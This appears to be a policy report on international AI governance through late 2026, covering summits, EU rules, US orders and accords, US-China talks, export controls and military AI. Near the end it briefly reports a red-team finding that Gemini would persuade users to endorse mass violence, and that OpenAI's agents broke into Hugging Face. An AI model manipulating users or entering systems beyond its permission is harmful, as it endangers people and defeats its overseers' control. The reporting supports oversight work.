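Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 participating countries and the EU agreed that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported an international scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the risks. Later summits gave less attention to catastrophic risks.

| Summit | What governments agreed | United States | China |
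|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | The most advanced AI carries serious risks that countries should study together | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work out which risks are too severe to accept | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | Didn't sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Countries would share AI's benefits and take part in voluntary projects | Signed | Signed |

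The promise in Seoul to work on common thresholds was the most relevant to a race, because such thresholds could have set a point at which every developer should stop. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the summit didn't adopt any. France used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, Britain partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security.

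More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. The American signature is weak evidence of progress, because the declaration contained no binding commitments and the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. The United States and China have signed the same text only when it required almost nothing of them.

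The network of safety institutes has lasted better. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They have tested models together, partly to find out why the same test can give different results in different places. In December 2025 they took "safety" out of the network's name and described its work as measurement, evaluation and science. Shared testing methods would be useful for a treaty, because rivals are more likely to accept results from a test they have agreed on. But China isn't a member, and the network can't require anyone to act on its findings.

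In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, which includes both the United States and China, created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel can only advise governments, and neither it nor the Dialogue has a mandate that covers military AI.

### Rules in Europe and Washington

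The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, using the fines and market restrictions described earlier. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

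Under the EU AI Act, American and Chinese developers that sell the same kind of model in Europe have the same duties, and the AI Office can demand documents or examine the model to check compliance. But the Act exempts military uses, and a Chinese company can avoid it by staying out of the European market. At the start of December, the Office had held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know whether the Office would delay a model that a powerful company wanted to release.

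In July the EU postponed a different set of duties, for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. Some now begin in December 2027 and others in August 2028. European leaders worried about losing business to American and Chinese companies, and the technical standards weren't ready. The delay is a sign of competitive pressure, but weak evidence about the race to build more capable models, because the rules for those models still took effect.

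In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that directs the government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. No American developer would lose ground to another if all had to wait the same 30 days, but the order may not delay releases at all, because 30 days is the maximum and developers can use the time for their own final checks. The order also covers only hacking, and the next president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's.

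The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories later accepted some deadlines, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. By the end of December, each company must form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop its models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By the end of January, each company must have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent committee of its board must review its compliance.

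These dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor by 31 December or it doesn't. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge if each company picks its own auditor and the results stay private. The accord also has no Chinese signatories, so it can't reassure an American company that fears China more than it fears its domestic rivals.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

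On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called this round of trade talks the countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), but they had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, at a meeting that had no follow-up.

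Five days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised one in November.

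It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that doesn't seem to have been the promised exchange, because Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November that it was still due that month. Neither government is known to have published an outcome by early December.

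In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

The governments haven't published details that the incident channel needs. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Under California's law, such reports go to the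 state, so the US government might not be the first to learn of an accident it was supposed to report to China.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions and called for a shared definition of serious risk, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for a side that fails to report. The consequences would be the hardest to agree on, because a government could hide an accident without anyone noticing unless it did visible damage in the other country.

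Like Britain's biological defences, even a good channel between the two governments would limit the damage from an AI race but do little to ease the competition. It would mainly help when one country's AI agents break into the other's systems and the victim has to decide whether it is under attack. Avoiding an accidental war would still be very valuable. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Such a habit might eventually make a harder agreement possible.

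Experts disagree about how the balance of power affects the talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to approve the talks, though Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Both could be right, because a country that feels safely ahead may agree to a hotline, while one that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind.

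### Two readings of export controls

Since October 2022, US administrations have both tightened and loosened limits on chip sales to China. Biden expanded the limits in 2023 and 2024. Trump stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December he approved sales of the more powerful H200.

On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese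 ministries objected and one warned of countermeasures.

Supporters think the chip controls slow a rival and so give the leader time to be careful. There is good evidence that the controls slow a rival. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been one. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

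Critics think the controls speed up the race by convincing China that it has to build everything itself. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips. Scarcity also rewards developers who find ways to train good models with less computing power, and those methods would make any future limit on computing power harder to enforce. Supporters can reply that China had wanted to make its own chips since at least 2015, so the controls strengthened an existing ambition.

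In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by enmity, so the effect of export controls depends on how much they change each. A lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of 0.5. If export controls double the lead and change nothing else, safety rises to 1. If they double enmity too, it stays at 0.5. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case is more realistic.

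The formula also treats the United States as a single team. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and a longer lead over China gives it no extra time against Anthropic or Google. The government would have to make all of them use the lead for safety, and it hasn't. Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a reason to stay ahead, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. The controls probably slow China, but there is little sign that they have made American developers more careful.

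Export controls could still be useful in a bargain in which the United States offers China better chips in return for inspections. Export records would also help inspectors work out where the chips are. But the American government has kept chips out of the AI talks, and Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years simply because they will be out of date by then. Not all American allies want tighter controls. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country makes the most advanced chip-making machines, opposes an American bill that would further restrict their sale to China, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

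### Human control of weapons

In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. With this, China joined a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made in 2022. Neither China nor the United States gave up much by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a broader understanding, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, and does not mention weapons. The 2024 commitment is narrower,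 but firmer because both governments put it in writing.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The difference matters for drones because one approval in the morning could cover hundreds of attacks that software chooses during the day. American policy already gives commanders some discretion, since a Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without fixing a level.

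Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step. Armies also have a strong reason to remove it, because it slows them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

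Both countries have avoided more detailed promises. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for military AI, but neither the United States nor China did. China has since issued a joint statement with the Netherlands, which started that series of conferences, supporting international rules on military AI. China gives up little by doing this while the rules remain unwritten, though its diplomats would find it awkward to oppose them later. Bessent said competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the Shenzhen understanding. The understanding doesn't seem to affect the competition either, since it doesn't stop either side from building AI weapons as fast as it can.

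### Where funders had a part

The table applies three tests to the main steps.

| Step | Does it constrain both the United States and China? | Can others check compliance? | Did risk-mitigation funding play a traceable part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Hardly, because the promises are vague | No | Indirectly, through people whom funded groups had trained |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Only developers that sell in Europe | Yes, the AI Office can investigate | Yes, in advocacy and testing methods |
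| US executive order of June 2026 | No, it is aimed at American developers | Partly, through early access | None known |
| White House Accord | No, American companies only | Partly, through auditors | None known |
| US-China incident channel | Both, but only to share information | Poorly, if a government stays silent | None known |
| Chip export controls | No, they restrict China | Partly, despite smuggling and rented computing | Yes, through CSET |
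| Human control of military AI | Both, if Bessent's account is right | No | Possibly, through expert talks |

Export controls are among the state actions most clearly linked to a grant, but they restrict only one of the rivals. The EU's rules are the best example that funders who want to ease a race can point to. Founders Pledge supported those rules in the first half of 2026 with grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two research groups that were developing tests for the EU's AI Office to detect whether models manipulate people. Founders Pledge thought the Office had the authority to police manipulation but lacked the capacity.

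FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even when it refused the same request made directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. But this improvement came before the grant and probably took Google little effort. The grant will affect the race only if the AI Office uses the new tests to make several competitors fix a problem they would rather ignore.

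Another $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard that displays test results. The coalition also designed a common format for recording these results, which CAISI has adopted, but the grant was not for that work.

Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge believed political support for them had weakened and that the government could quickly dismantle the AI Security Institute. A few months later the government promised the institute another £120 million. The campaign may have helped, but in the meantime OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave ministers a much more obvious reason to pay for testing.
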